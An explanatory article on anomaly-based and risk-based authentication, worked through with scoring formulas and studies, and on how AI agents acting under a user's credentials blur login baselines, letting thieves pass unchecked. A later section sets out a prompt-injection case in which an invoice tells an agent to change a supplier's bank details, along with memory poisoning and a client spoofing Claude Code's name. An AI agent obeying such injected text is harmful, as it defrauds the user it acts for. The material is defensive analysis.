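# Anomaly-based access control when AI agents act under human users' credentials

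## How a service judges whether an account is being used by its owner

Anomaly-based access control protects online accounts by learning what is normal for each account and challenging activity that departs from it. Large services use it in addition to passwords because a correct password is weak evidence that the owner is logging in. People reuse passwords, and attackers use software to try leaked ones on many sites. Engineers designed these checks for human users, but people now also let AI agents use their accounts. An agent here is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a shell (a command line) or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). It often uses the same password or open browser session as the person it works for. How this affects the checks depends on how they treat a person who is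 the only user of an account.

### Credentials, sessions and tokens

The user is the person who owns the account, and the service is the website, application or API that receives a request and must allow or refuse it. A credential is anything the service accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, cookie, key or token. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. A hospital's system may authenticate two doctors equally well but let only one delete a diagnosis.

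After a successful login, the service opens a session so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every request. It gives the browser a secret, usually in a cookie, and accepts later requests that carry it. An access token serves a similar purpose for applications. It is a string that the service issues after login or consent, and it lets its holder make certain requests for a limited time. The current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) forbid services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left the application.

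Ordinary cookies and tokens work for whoever holds them. In 2023 attackers broke into the customer-support system of Okta, a company that runs logins for other companies. They took session tokens from files that customers had uploaded and used them to take over sessions those customers had already authenticated. A stronger password check would have made no difference, because the customers had already logged in. Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense*, cite the case as a reason to look beyond the login.

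### How risk-based authentication scores a login

A service can protect accounts against stolen passwords by asking for a second proof of identity at every login, but few people accept this voluntarily. In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) report adoption rates of about 4% on Facebook in 2021 and 2.5% on Twitter. Risk-based authentication is a compromise in which the service asks for more proof only when a login looks unusual for that account.

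When someone enters a password, the service records features of the login. The most important is the IP address, from which the service derives the network operator and the country. The user agent string, a line of text that the browser sends, identifies the browser, its version and the operating system. The service may also record the time of day, the language setting and the screen resolution. It can also measure how long a small packet takes to reach the device and come back, which helps to detect a login that appears to come from Oslo but starts on another continent.

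The service compares these values with the login history, which stores the values from earlier successful logins and serves as the account's behavioural baseline, or record of what is normal. It calculates a risk score from the comparison and uses thresholds to class the score as low, medium or high. If the score is low, the user gets in without seeing any sign of a check. If it is medium, the service runs a step-up check, which asks for extra proof such as a code sent by email or an approval on the user's phone. If it is high, the service may refuse the login, though services rarely do this because a wrongly refused owner has no way to recover access. After a successful login, the service adds the new values to the history, so the baseline changes as the user's behaviour does.

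Administrators have to choose the thresholds, and neither extreme works. If any score above zero triggers a check, the user has to give a second proof of identity every time. If no score is high enough to trigger a check, every thief with the right password gets in.

Services mostly keep their scoring secret. The best-known public formula comes from David Freeman and colleagues, who tried it on LinkedIn logins in 2016, and outside tests suggest that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn itself have used something similar. As Wiefling and colleagues state it, with lighter notation here, the score S of a login to the account of user u with feature values x₁ to xₙ is:

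S = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | u, legitimate)] × … × [p(xₙ) / p(xₙ | u, legitimate)] × [p(u | attack) / p(u | legitimate)]

The numerator of each feature's fraction, p(x), is the share of all logins at the service that show this value. It serves as an estimate of the chance that a stranger's login would show it. The denominator, p(x | u, legitimate), is the share of this user's past logins that show it. A fraction below 1 lowers the score because the value is more common in this user's logins than in all logins, and a fraction above 1 raises it. Multiplying the fractions treats the features as independent, which is only roughly true because a new phone changes several of them at once.

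The last fraction depends only on the account, not on the details of the login. Its denominator, p(u | legitimate), is the user's share of all logins at the service. Its numerator, p(u | attack), is the probability that an attack targets this user. A service with no data on attacks can assume that all users are equally likely targets and set the numerator to 1 divided by the number of users. The fraction then equals the average number of logins per user divided by this user's number of logins. Someone who logs in ten times as often as the average user gets one tenth of the average user's score, other things being equal.

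A made-up example with one feature, the network, shows the arithmetic. Ana has 100 past logins, 90 of them from her home internet provider. Among all users the home provider has a share of 0.05, and a certain cloud provider has a share of 0.02. Ana has never logged in from the cloud provider. A zero in the denominator would make the score infinite, so the service counts an unseen value as 0.01. Leaving out the last fraction, which is the same for all of Ana's logins at a given moment, the scores are:

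- home provider: 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056
- cloud provider: 0.02 / 0.01 = 2

The cloud login is 36 times riskier by this measure. With a threshold of 1, the service lets Ana in from home without an extra check, but sends a code to her phone when a login comes from the cloud provider.

Considering more features can change that outcome. Suppose the cloud login comes from Ana's usual browser, which she has used every time and which accounts for a fifth of all logins at the service. The browser multiplies the cloud score by 0.2, lowering it from 2 to 0.4. A familiar browser can therefore offset an unfamiliar network, and how much it can do so depends on calibration.

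The flat 0.01 is also a simplification. It would give a network with almost no users anywhere a score close to zero, which is absurd. In *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) smoothed the probabilities by interpolation and split each feature into finer and coarser parts. They weighted the exact IP address at 0.6, the network operator at 0.3 and the country at 0.1. A new address on Ana's usual network therefore looks less strange than one on another continent.

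### What the scoring achieves in practice

A much larger test used data from Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. Between February 2020 and February 2021, Wiefling and colleagues recorded 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of Telenor's single sign-on service, a shared login for products such as cloud storage and billing. 12.5 million of the attempts succeeded. The researchers replayed the legitimate logins in order, scored each one against the history available at that moment, and counted how often the account's owner would have faced a step-up check.

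The researchers set the thresholds against four types of attacker, all of whom know the victim's password. The naive attacker connects from a random address anywhere in the world. The VPN attacker knows the victim's country, appears to connect from it and uses a popular browser. The targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser and imitates them. The researchers represented the very targeted attacker by replaying 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team had found among the successful logins.

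The table gives the median number of logins per step-up check for legitimate users with 12 logins on record.

| Share of attacks blocked | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no checks | 12 | 12 |

To block 99% of targeted attackers, the system must thus check an owner with that much history at one in four logins. The real takeovers were harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The system could stop 78% of them by checking the owner at one in six logins, but to stop 90% it had to check the owner at every login.

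In these figures, an attacker counts as "blocked" when faced with a step-up check, on the assumption that the attacker will fail it. Attackers sometimes pass. Alnour and colleagues recount that in 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's stolen password kept sending approval requests until the contractor accepted one.

Some users also faced more checks than others. Telenor's customers logged in only 3.8 times on average. When the system was set to block 99% of VPN or targeted attackers, a user with four logins on record was asked for further proof at every second login, and the average daily user at every fourth. People who logged in weekly or less often were asked almost every time, probably because browsers update and IP addresses change between visits. The researchers therefore suggest looser thresholds for services that people visit rarely.

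Such settings still stop most real attacks, because most attackers make little effort to blend in. About 97% of the attacks the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country.

An extended version of the formula also weighs how often each feature value has appeared in failed logins. This extra information made the scores worse for every attacker model. Attackers tend to choose popular browsers, so the extended formula also treated legitimate users of those browsers as more suspicious.

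The smaller 2021 study by Wiefling and colleagues had reported better results. It covered 9,555 logins by 780 medical students on an e-learning site from August 2018 to June 2020. The formula stopped 99% of targeted attackers while requiring one check in 12 logins, even though most of the students lived in the same city and so resembled one another. With a simpler rule, which only checks whether the address, location and browser have appeared before, a tiny change in the threshold cut the share of targeted attackers stopped from 98% to 75%.

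### What large services react to

These studies test a known formula on recorded data. To find out what working services do, researchers have had to create accounts, build up a history and then log in from an unusual location.

Between December 2017 and March 2018, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth tested how eight services judge whether a login comes from the account's owner (*Is This Really You?*, 2019). They gave each of 28 fictitious people an IP address and a virtual computer, and used scripted browsers to produce up to 20 sessions of plausible activity per person. GOG.com, a games shop, asked for more proof of identity after any change of IP address, even within the same building. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn asked for it when the new address was in another country. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud did not react to a change of address alone. Google weighed several features together.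 It sent a warning email when only the browser or the screen resolution changed, and asked for more proof when address, browser and time all changed at once.

The researchers routed the more distant logins through Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. When the cloud address was in Germany, the accounts' home country, only GOG.com required a step-up check. So in 2018, several large services would probably have allowed Ana's cloud login if the data centre had been in her own country.

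The same study found that all five services that issued step-up checks offered a code, by email, text message, app or phone call depending on the service. Google also let users press a button on a second device or enter the city they usually sign in from, and Facebook asked some users to identify photographs of their friends.

Makowski and Pöhn (2023) retested Google, Amazon and Facebook in November and December 2022 for *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* and found the services' behaviour harder to predict. Google challenged a login from an unfamiliar public Wi-Fi network if the account had required a phone number at creation. It did not challenge accounts that the researchers had opened on an Android phone without a number, even when they added one later. Changes of language, login time or screen resolution seldom had any effect at any of the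 three. Facebook blocked some accounts after logins through foreign addresses and gave no reason. Amazon responded by asking for the password again, together with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. These checks do little to stop a person who has stolen the password.

Many popular sites do not block a login that differs sharply from the owner's earlier ones. For *A Study of Multi-Factor and Risk-Based Authentication Availability* (2023), Gavazzi, Williams and colleagues built up account histories at 208 popular sites from a Linux computer in Boston, then logged in from Bulgaria with a different operating system, browser and screen size. Only 22% of the sites stopped this login, which the researchers meant to look like an obvious hijacking. The share would rise to 73% if people signed in through a protected single sign-on provider wherever a site allowed it. Much of the web's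 anomaly checking therefore happens at a few large companies that handle logins for other sites.

Some of those companies also use risk-based checks when someone asks to reset a password. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, a 2024 study of account recovery, found them at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon.

### From the login to everything after it

Someone who steals a session never passes through the login check. Behaviour analytics also compares what an account does after login with a baseline. Vendors often sell it as UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics), where entities are devices and other non-human things on the network.

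NIST calls the equivalent practice session monitoring, or continuous authentication. Its July 2025 guidance permits but does not require it. The guidance lists signals such as usage patterns, velocity and timing; behavioural biometrics such as typing cadence; device and browser characteristics; geolocation; and properties of the IP address, such as whether it belongs to a block known for abuse. A service that detects possible fraud should ask the user to authenticate again, end the session or alert support staff. Any service that monitors sessions must include the monitoring in a privacy risk assessment, because a record of someone's typing and location is itself sensitive.

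Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind, from work at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*. They tested a reduced version on public records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team (testers playing the attacker) had broken into accounts. In a company network, every move from one machine to another leaves a login record, so the records trace what an account does throughout the day as well as its first login.

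For each user and each day, the system counts logins, failures, machines and active hours. It measures how new or rare those machines and hours are compared with the user's previous 14 days, and how far the day's totals depart from the user's average. It also compares the user with peers who have similar habits. An isolation forest then turns these measurements into a score. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and gives the highest anomaly scores to data points that end up alone after few splits.

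The test showed that quiet attacks are harder to detect than noisy ones, which matters because an attacker who already has a working password or cookie has little need to make noise. The researchers injected synthetic attacks into real traffic and measured how often an attack day would rank as more suspicious than an ordinary day, with 50% expected by chance. For noisy attacks, such as guessing passwords in bulk or probing dozens of machines, the figure was 97% or more. It was 70% for a few successful logins from a computer new to the account, and 64% for a slow intruder who tried two or three unfamiliar machines at night.

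### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 1 million logins, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate logins. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of the alarms are real.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the check caught all 100, that share would still be about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

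The example's takeover rate and false-alarm rate both favor the detector. Telenor had 87 known takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about 7 per million, compared with 100 per million in the example. Undiscovered takeovers would raise the true number, but counting only the known ones, the same detector would be right about once in 1,450 alarms. The example also assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, whereas blocking 99% of targeted attackers at Telenor meant challenging the average user, who had about four logins on record, at every second login.

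Risk-based authentication can tolerate many false alarms because the owner can clear each one by typing a code, without involving an employee. False alarms after login take more work, since an alert often goes to an analyst. In the Los Alamos test, 60 of 13,102 user-days contained red-team activity. The system that Ghantasala and colleagues built raised about ten alerts a day over 16 days and found 7 of the 60. Fewer than 5% of its alerts were real, and a simple rule that counted unfamiliar machines ranked the user-days slightly better overall. The sample included every compromised account but only a tenth of the others, so the share of real alerts would probably have been even lower in the full network.

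The paper reports this as a negative result from a reduced system on one data set, but the complaint behind it is general. *Rising From the Ashes*, a 2026 survey of security problems by Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, observes that both rule-based and learned systems for catching insiders still produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

### What the method assumes

Every version of the method assumes that each account is used by one person. In the formula, p(x | u, legitimate) describes a single user's habits. If two parties use the account with the owner's consent, their habits are combined in one record, and the score has no term for which of them is logging in. An AI agent that uses Ana's password adds to the same history as Ana. Human arrangements can also fit the assumption poorly. Wiefling and colleagues point out that people in rural Myanmar rely on the staff of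 mobile-phone shops to set up their accounts, so many unrelated accounts start on one connection. Data from Norway cannot show how well the formula would work there.

The history must also be free of intruders' activity. If an undetected intruder is already active while the service builds the baseline, the service will treat the intruder's habits as normal. New employees and new customers pose a milder problem, because they have hardly any history to compare with.

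This method also requires the owner's habits to be fairly steady. People change phones, move house and travel, and a finance department works odd hours in applications it rarely uses at the end of every quarter. A system that adapts slowly to such changes keeps asking the owner to verify their identity, but one that adapts quickly also learns quickly to accept an intruder's behavior as normal.

The method also cannot catch an attacker who looks enough like the owner. It works well against strangers abroad but less well against the takeovers that Telenor's security team found, some of which may have involved the victim's own device or network.

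Finally, the step-up check relies on the owner being available and on nobody else being able to answer it. Ana can clear a false alarm in a few seconds if she is logging in herself and has her phone beside her. If she is asleep, even a legitimate login waits or fails.

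## What happens when an agent uses the same credentials

An agent that uses a user's credential impersonates the user, with the user's consent, and its requests look to the service as if they came from the user. The alternative is delegation, in which the credential identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. Impersonation is common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, reports that services often cannot tell agents from users. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identity. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, and others let agents inherit credentials meant for people.

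### How an agent gets the user's access

An agent that works through a browser extension doesn't need the user's password if the user has already signed in. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, the company's extension reads the page the user has open, then clicks, types and fills in forms on signed-in sites. The browser attaches the session cookie to each request, whether Ana or the agent clicked the button. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can use the same extension to reach any site the user is signed in to. Anthropic says Claude Code pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it.

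Perplexity's Comet browser has a similar assistant built in, and a lawsuit by Amazon has made its traffic unusually well documented. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon directly. An appeals court relied on that fact in August 2026 when it lifted an order against the assistant, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the assistant's requests from a human customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

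A cloud browser looks quite different to the service, because the correct password and second-factor code come from a data centre and a browser the service has no record of. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate remote computer, with its own cookies and none of the user's saved passwords or open sessions. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses. The user types the password into a secure form, which passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The user also completes any second-factor check. The agent can then use the session for later tasks until it expires, even while the user's computer is off. OpenAI added this sign-in form on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

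Some developers skip the login by copying cookies from the user's browser into a cloud browser. A session that began on a home computer then continues from a data centre, which looks the same to the service as a stolen session.

Other browsers run on the user's own device but keep a separate profile. The one in OpenAI's desktop app does not use the user's Chrome profile, so they have to sign in again. The IP address is familiar, but the cookies and perhaps the browser are new.

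An agent can also be an ordinary program that runs with the user's rights. OpenClaw, a self-hosted open-source agent, can run on a workstation or a virtual machine and use the tokens available there. In a February 2026 security analysis, Microsoft warned that OpenClaw inherits the trust given to the machine and to every identity it can use. The agent's requests come from the user's home or office if it runs on the user's computer, and from a data centre if it runs on a rented server.

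Finally, a user can give the agent a copy of a token or key. Early in 2026, many developers gave outside agents the access tokens from their Google or Anthropic accounts, and the agents used the companies' AI models at the subscription's flat price. A token doesn't contain a network address, so the requests come from wherever the agent runs.

| Route | Network address | New login? | What the service receives |
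|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser | the user's | no | the existing cookie, from the usual browser |
| Separate browser on the user's device | the user's | yes | the right password, from a new browser profile |
| Cloud browser, user signs in | data centre | yes | the right password and code, from a new browser |
| Cloud browser with a copied cookie | data centre | no | the existing cookie, from a new place |
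| Program with the user's rights | the user's, if on the user's computer | sometimes | the user's tokens, keys or cookies |
| Copied token or key | wherever the agent runs | no | a valid token or key |

Some agents identify themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically, so services can check the signature to confirm that the requests come from ChatGPT. Without that check, a service has only the features in the table to rely on.

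### One history, two sets of habits

Once an agent has used an account for a while, the login history describes two parties. The chance that a login to the account shows some feature value x is then a mixture:

p(x | account) = (1 − λ) p(x | person) + λ p(x | agent)

Here λ is the agent's share of the recorded activity, between 0 and 1. The risk formula uses the person's habits, p(x | person), but a service that cannot tell the person's activity from the agent's can only measure p(x | account).

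Ana's history held 100 logins, 90 from her home provider and none from the cloud provider. The home provider's share of all logins at the service was 0.05, and the cloud provider's was 0.02. Suppose Ana starts using an agent that always logs in from that cloud. The first cloud login scores 2, above the threshold of 1. Ana confirms it with a code, and the service adds the cloud provider to her history.

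When the history holds one cloud login out of 101, the next attempt scores 2.02. When it holds two out of 102, the next attempt scores 1.02. Ana has to confirm both of these attempts as well. By the fourth attempt, the history holds three cloud logins out of 103, so the score drops to 0.69 and the service no longer requires her to confirm.

After 100 agent logins, and none by Ana in the meantime, λ is 0.5. The scores are:

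- home provider: 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.90) = 0.11
- cloud provider: 0.02 / (0.5 × 1) = 0.04

A thief who has Ana's password and rents a machine from the same cloud provider now looks almost three times safer than Ana does at home.

The agent's logins affect Ana's score much less than the score of a thief logging in from the cloud. Ana's own habits keep a weight of at least 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.5 her score can at most double, while the cloud score has fallen by a factor of 50. These figures leave out the part of the formula that favours frequent users. The account now has twice as many logins, so if the average user's total has not changed, this part halves every score. Ana's home score then returns to its original value, and the thief's is 100 times lower than before the agent used the account.

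Ana would face extra checks at home only if the agent's logins left too few of hers in the record. If the service keeps only the latest 100 logins, this happens once the agent makes more than about 94% of them. Agents can reach a similar share, at least of activity after login. In February 2026, Google restricted accounts that used outside agents with its coding product Antigravity. Outside traffic made up more than 90% of the activity in many cases, according to a post by Varun Mohan, who runs the product, reported by PiunikaWeb (2026).

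Because the formula treats features as independent, it also accepts combinations that neither Ana nor the agent has ever used. Suppose the agent always uses a different browser from Ana's. Her usual browser accounts for a fifth of all logins at the service and now half of the logins in the account's history, so it multiplies a score by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. With that browser, a login from the cloud scores 0.016 and a login from Ana's home scores 0.044. The formula therefore ranks the cloud login as safer, even though nobody has ever logged in to the account from the cloud with that browser.

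Cancelling the agent does not remove its logins from Ana's history. If the service keeps every login, Ana would have to log in another 4,800 times from elsewhere before a cloud login scored 1 again. Deleting old entries would make the agent's logins stop affecting her scores sooner. Wiefling and colleagues examined shorter histories for privacy reasons and found that a service could limit what it stored while still balancing security and convenience.

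The theft would be harder than the example suggests at a service that scores exact addresses as well as networks. A machine rented from the same cloud will usually have a different address from the agent's, which such a service can detect. This helps less if the agent's own address changes between sessions.

The value of λ also depends on what the service counts. A cloud browser that stays signed in for weeks adds few logins, and an extension in Ana's browser adds none. So an agent could account for 2% of the logins to her account but 80% of the activity in it. The login history would then still mostly reflect Ana's behaviour, while the baseline that behaviour analytics uses after login would mostly reflect the agent's.

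### Speed, night work and parallel sessions

Agents similarly weaken limits on what an account does after login. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive at Exabeam, a security company, points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds. The observation is hard to dispute, though Exabeam has a commercial interest in the subject.

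Suppose Ana opens about 40 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A simple check raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, or 70 records. Then an agent starts doing the job every other day with her credentials and opens about 400 records a day, with the same day-to-day variation. The mean of the combined daily counts is 220, and their standard deviation is about 180 because they fall into two widely separated clusters. The alert threshold rises to about 760. An intruder could copy 700 records in a day without raising an alert, although neither Ana nor the agent opens close to that many.

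Once an agent has worked through several nights, no hour is new for the account, so the hour of the day is no longer informative. The slow night-time intrusion in the test by Ghantasala and colleagues was already the hardest attack to detect, and on such an account it would have one fewer unusual feature.

"Impossible travel" checks flag two logins that are too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available. Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, has a detection rule for Microsoft's login service called *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*. The rule raises an alert when one user signs in from places at least 500 km apart within 90 minutes, at an implied speed of 800 km/h or more. Elastic's justification is that "legitimate users authenticate from one location at a time". If Ana signs in at home at 9:00 and signs her cloud browser in at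 9:30 from a data centre 1,000 km away, her apparent speed is 2,000 km/h.

Whether an agent sets off the alert depends on details that have little to do with how risky its activity is. A data centre 400 km away is too close to trigger it. Two logins within the same minute don't trigger it either, because the published query calculates no speed when the gap is zero whole minutes. The rule also ignores background token renewals, which routinely pass through cloud regions unrelated to the user, so an agent working from a copied token may never trigger it. Microsoft's own check for unfamiliar sign-in properties does cover background sign-ins, and Microsoft advises looking more closely at alerts from those sign-ins because someone may be replaying a stolen token.

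An administrator can stop repeated alerts by exempting the cloud network the agent runs on. Elastic warns against exempting cloud networks in general, because attackers rent machines there, and recommends an exception only for the specific network operator that staff use. Even this narrower exception would also suppress alerts about a credential thief who rents a machine from the same operator.

Sometimes the exemption happens automatically. Microsoft's "atypical travel" check ignores locations that other people in the organization use regularly. If many of Ana's colleagues adopt the same cloud agent, the check may ignore the agent's location for everyone, including people who have no agent. The risk formula, by contrast, gives cloud logins to those people's accounts a higher risk score. If agents raise the cloud provider's share of all logins from 0.02 to 0.05, a cloud login to an account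 with no previous logins from that provider scores 5 instead of 2.

On a new account, the system may also learn the agent's behaviour instead of the person's. Microsoft's travel check learns a new user's behaviour for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. An agent that logs in every hour can supply all ten logins in a working day, before the person has formed any habits.

Ordinary agent use can closely match the profile of a compromised account, as OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* illustrates. Logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity and more simultaneous sessions than usual trigger the alerts. OpenAI's advice to users whose restrictions persist includes disabling browser extensions and automation tools and using one trusted device and network.

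### Legitimate agents locked out

In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its defences against outside programs that posed as Claude Code, its coding tool. In the process, its abuse filters automatically banned some users' accounts. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic acknowledged that the bans were a mistake and said the company was reversing them, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic did intend to block the outside programs, citing bugs and usage patterns that it could not diagnose, but developers suspected that the real reason was cost.

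The next month, Google restricted users who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity. Mohan wrote that "malicious usage" had degraded the service for others, but accepted that some of the restricted users had not known they were breaking the rules. Several people said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off only Antigravity. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one subscriber reported that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by default without telling them. Google later announced in the thread that it was automatically lifting the bans on all affected accounts.

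In April Anthropic suspended the account of OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, citing "suspicious" activity. It restored the account within hours, after his post about the suspension spread widely, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*.

Most of these cases are only partly false alarms. The owners had approved the agents, so a suspicion of theft would have been wrong, but the companies were also enforcing their terms and protecting scarce computing capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the company's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The mistaken bans of January are the clearest false alarms. These cases show that an owner can lose access because of an approved agent, but we can't estimate the error rate of any particular check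 from them, because none of the companies has published the signals behind its decisions.

A false alarm is also more disruptive when an agent is working, because a cloud agent that gets a step-up check at 3 am has to wait until Ana wakes up.

Ana could avoid the wait by letting the agent read her email, where the code arrives. The check would then no longer prove that she is present, and anyone who took control of the agent could pass it too. She could also approve every request on her phone without looking closely. South warns that agents will produce thousands of authorization requests and that people will come to approve them by reflex. In 2022, an attacker had to wear down an Uber contractor with approval requests, but a user who expects such requests from an agent may accept an attacker's on the first try.

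### Intruders who pass for the agent

Missed intruders leave less evidence than false alarms because a service can't report an intruder it didn't notice. The OpenCode case, part of the same dispute in January 2026, shows a related failure in which no tokens were stolen. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used valid tokens from paying users and sent headers that copied the client name of Claude Code, Anthropic's official program. Anthropic's servers treated its requests as coming from Claude Code until Anthropic improved its checks. An intruder with a stolen token can copy a client name in the same way.

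Microsoft's security analysis describes how this could happen with a self-hosted agent. An attacker publishes a malicious add-on, a user or the agent installs it, and the add-on gains access to the tokens stored with the agent. The attacker then uses those tokens through the normal interfaces. Microsoft notes that this activity often looks like legitimate automation unless the organization has strong monitoring and logging. It presents the attack as a plausible scenario rather than a specific incident, but adds that public reporting has documented malicious add-ons in the registries where users find them.

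Before Ana had an agent, automated use of her account from a data centre would have been suspicious for several reasons. Now the same signs have an innocent explanation, so an analyst may reasonably close the alert. Microsoft offers a separate check for tokens that appear in unfamiliar places, which it says is more likely than normal to produce false positives at low and medium risk levels. Agents that run on copied tokens give this check more harmless cases to flag.

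Attackers use agents too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude, including for cyber operations and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. So even if a service could tell that a request came from an agent built on Claude, it would still have to find out whose agent it was.

### A hijacked agent inside a valid session

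In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a stolen credential and never contacts the service that holds Ana's account.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to collect invoices from several suppliers and update her records in an online accounting service. One invoice contains an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The agent is already signed in to the service and has Ana's permission to edit records, which is the kind of work she gave it. If it follows the instruction, the service receives a well-formed request in a valid session from the usual IP address and browser.

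A login check cannot catch this because no login takes place. Rescoring the session partway through would not help either, since all the network and device features are the agent's usual ones. Asking Ana to authenticate again might make things worse, because she would truthfully confirm that the session is hers and the agent would continue. Only the action itself could reveal the attack, and only if a change of bank details is unusual for the account or the service asks Ana to approve that specific change.

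Anthropic says the protections for its agent in Chrome "aren't foolproof" and advises users to avoid financial transactions and sensitive personal data. OpenAI also says its safeguards do not eliminate every risk. Both companies designed their agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases. This gives a person control over those actions if the agent recognizes them as consequential and the person reads the request carefully.

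The effects can outlast a single session. Microsoft warns that injected text may alter an agent's memory, the saved notes and instructions that it consults on later tasks. An altered agent could repeat a harmful action many times, and the service would gradually record the action as normal for the account. One malicious post in a feed that many agents read could reach all of them, each in its own user's valid session.

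Microsoft describes a way agents can fail, and the vendors' warnings confirm that they take it seriously, but neither shows how often it happens in real accounts. Service logs alone are unlikely to show this either, because they attribute the agent's actions to the user.

### Agents that stay on the user's device

Much of the trouble with Ana's scores came from the cloud address. If her agent works through an extension in her own browser, it uses the same network, device and cookie as she does. For these features p(x | agent) equals p(x | person), so the mixture reduces to p(x | person) for any λ. Ana's home login still scores 0.056 after 100 agent tasks, and a thief logging in from the cloud still scores 2. A local agent therefore leaves the login baseline almost intact, which is a fair point in defense of existing checks.

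This answer covers only some agents. People have a practical reason to prefer cloud agents, which can work while the user's computer is off. Services can push people back towards local agents by blocking cloud ones. Some websites already block OpenAI's cloud browser, and OpenAI suggests that affected users open the page in their own browser.

A local agent can also change the account's activity after login. Anthropic suggests running its extension every evening to prepare for the next day, and advertises it for sorting files and for reviewing promotional emails before deleting them in bulk. These tasks can alter the hours, speed and volume of activity even when the address stays the same. The more closely the agent's activity resembles the user's, the harder it is for the service to tell who is acting. Amazon's complaint about Comet concerned this kind of agent.

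Using a familiar device does not protect against prompt injection. A hijacked local agent acts from Ana's home IP address, with her cookies, on any site where she is signed in. A hijacked agent in an isolated cloud browser has only the sessions she has opened in that browser.

For this reason Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device, with accounts and tokens created only for the agent. If Ana moves the agent to a rented machine and lets it keep using her password, she limits what a hijacked agent can reach on her laptop, but her login history starts to fill with cloud addresses.

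## Whether behaviour can tell an agent from a person

If a service could tell which activity on Ana's account came from her agent, it could sort the mixed history into two baselines without help from Ana or the agent's developer. The sorting would have to be very accurate. Suppose the history holds 100 logins by Ana and 100 by an agent in the cloud, and the service sorts them by how the visitor behaved after logging in. If it sorts them all correctly, Ana's record contains no cloud logins, and a new cloud login scores 2 against it, above the threshold of 1 that triggers a check. If it mistakes two of the agent's logins for Ana's, a new cloud login still triggers a check. If it mistakes three, the cloud provider accounts for 3 of the 103 entries in her record and the score falls to 0.69, so a thief who rents a machine from that provider would pass as Ana without a check.

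In 2026, several research teams reported lower error rates than that. They mostly tested detectors on agents from the training data, and on visits made entirely by a person or entirely by an agent.

### How agents type, scroll and click

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with human visitors on a website built for the study. Five of the agents are commercial: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. The human visitors, 56 undergraduates, did the same tasks on their own computers and made 546 visits in total.

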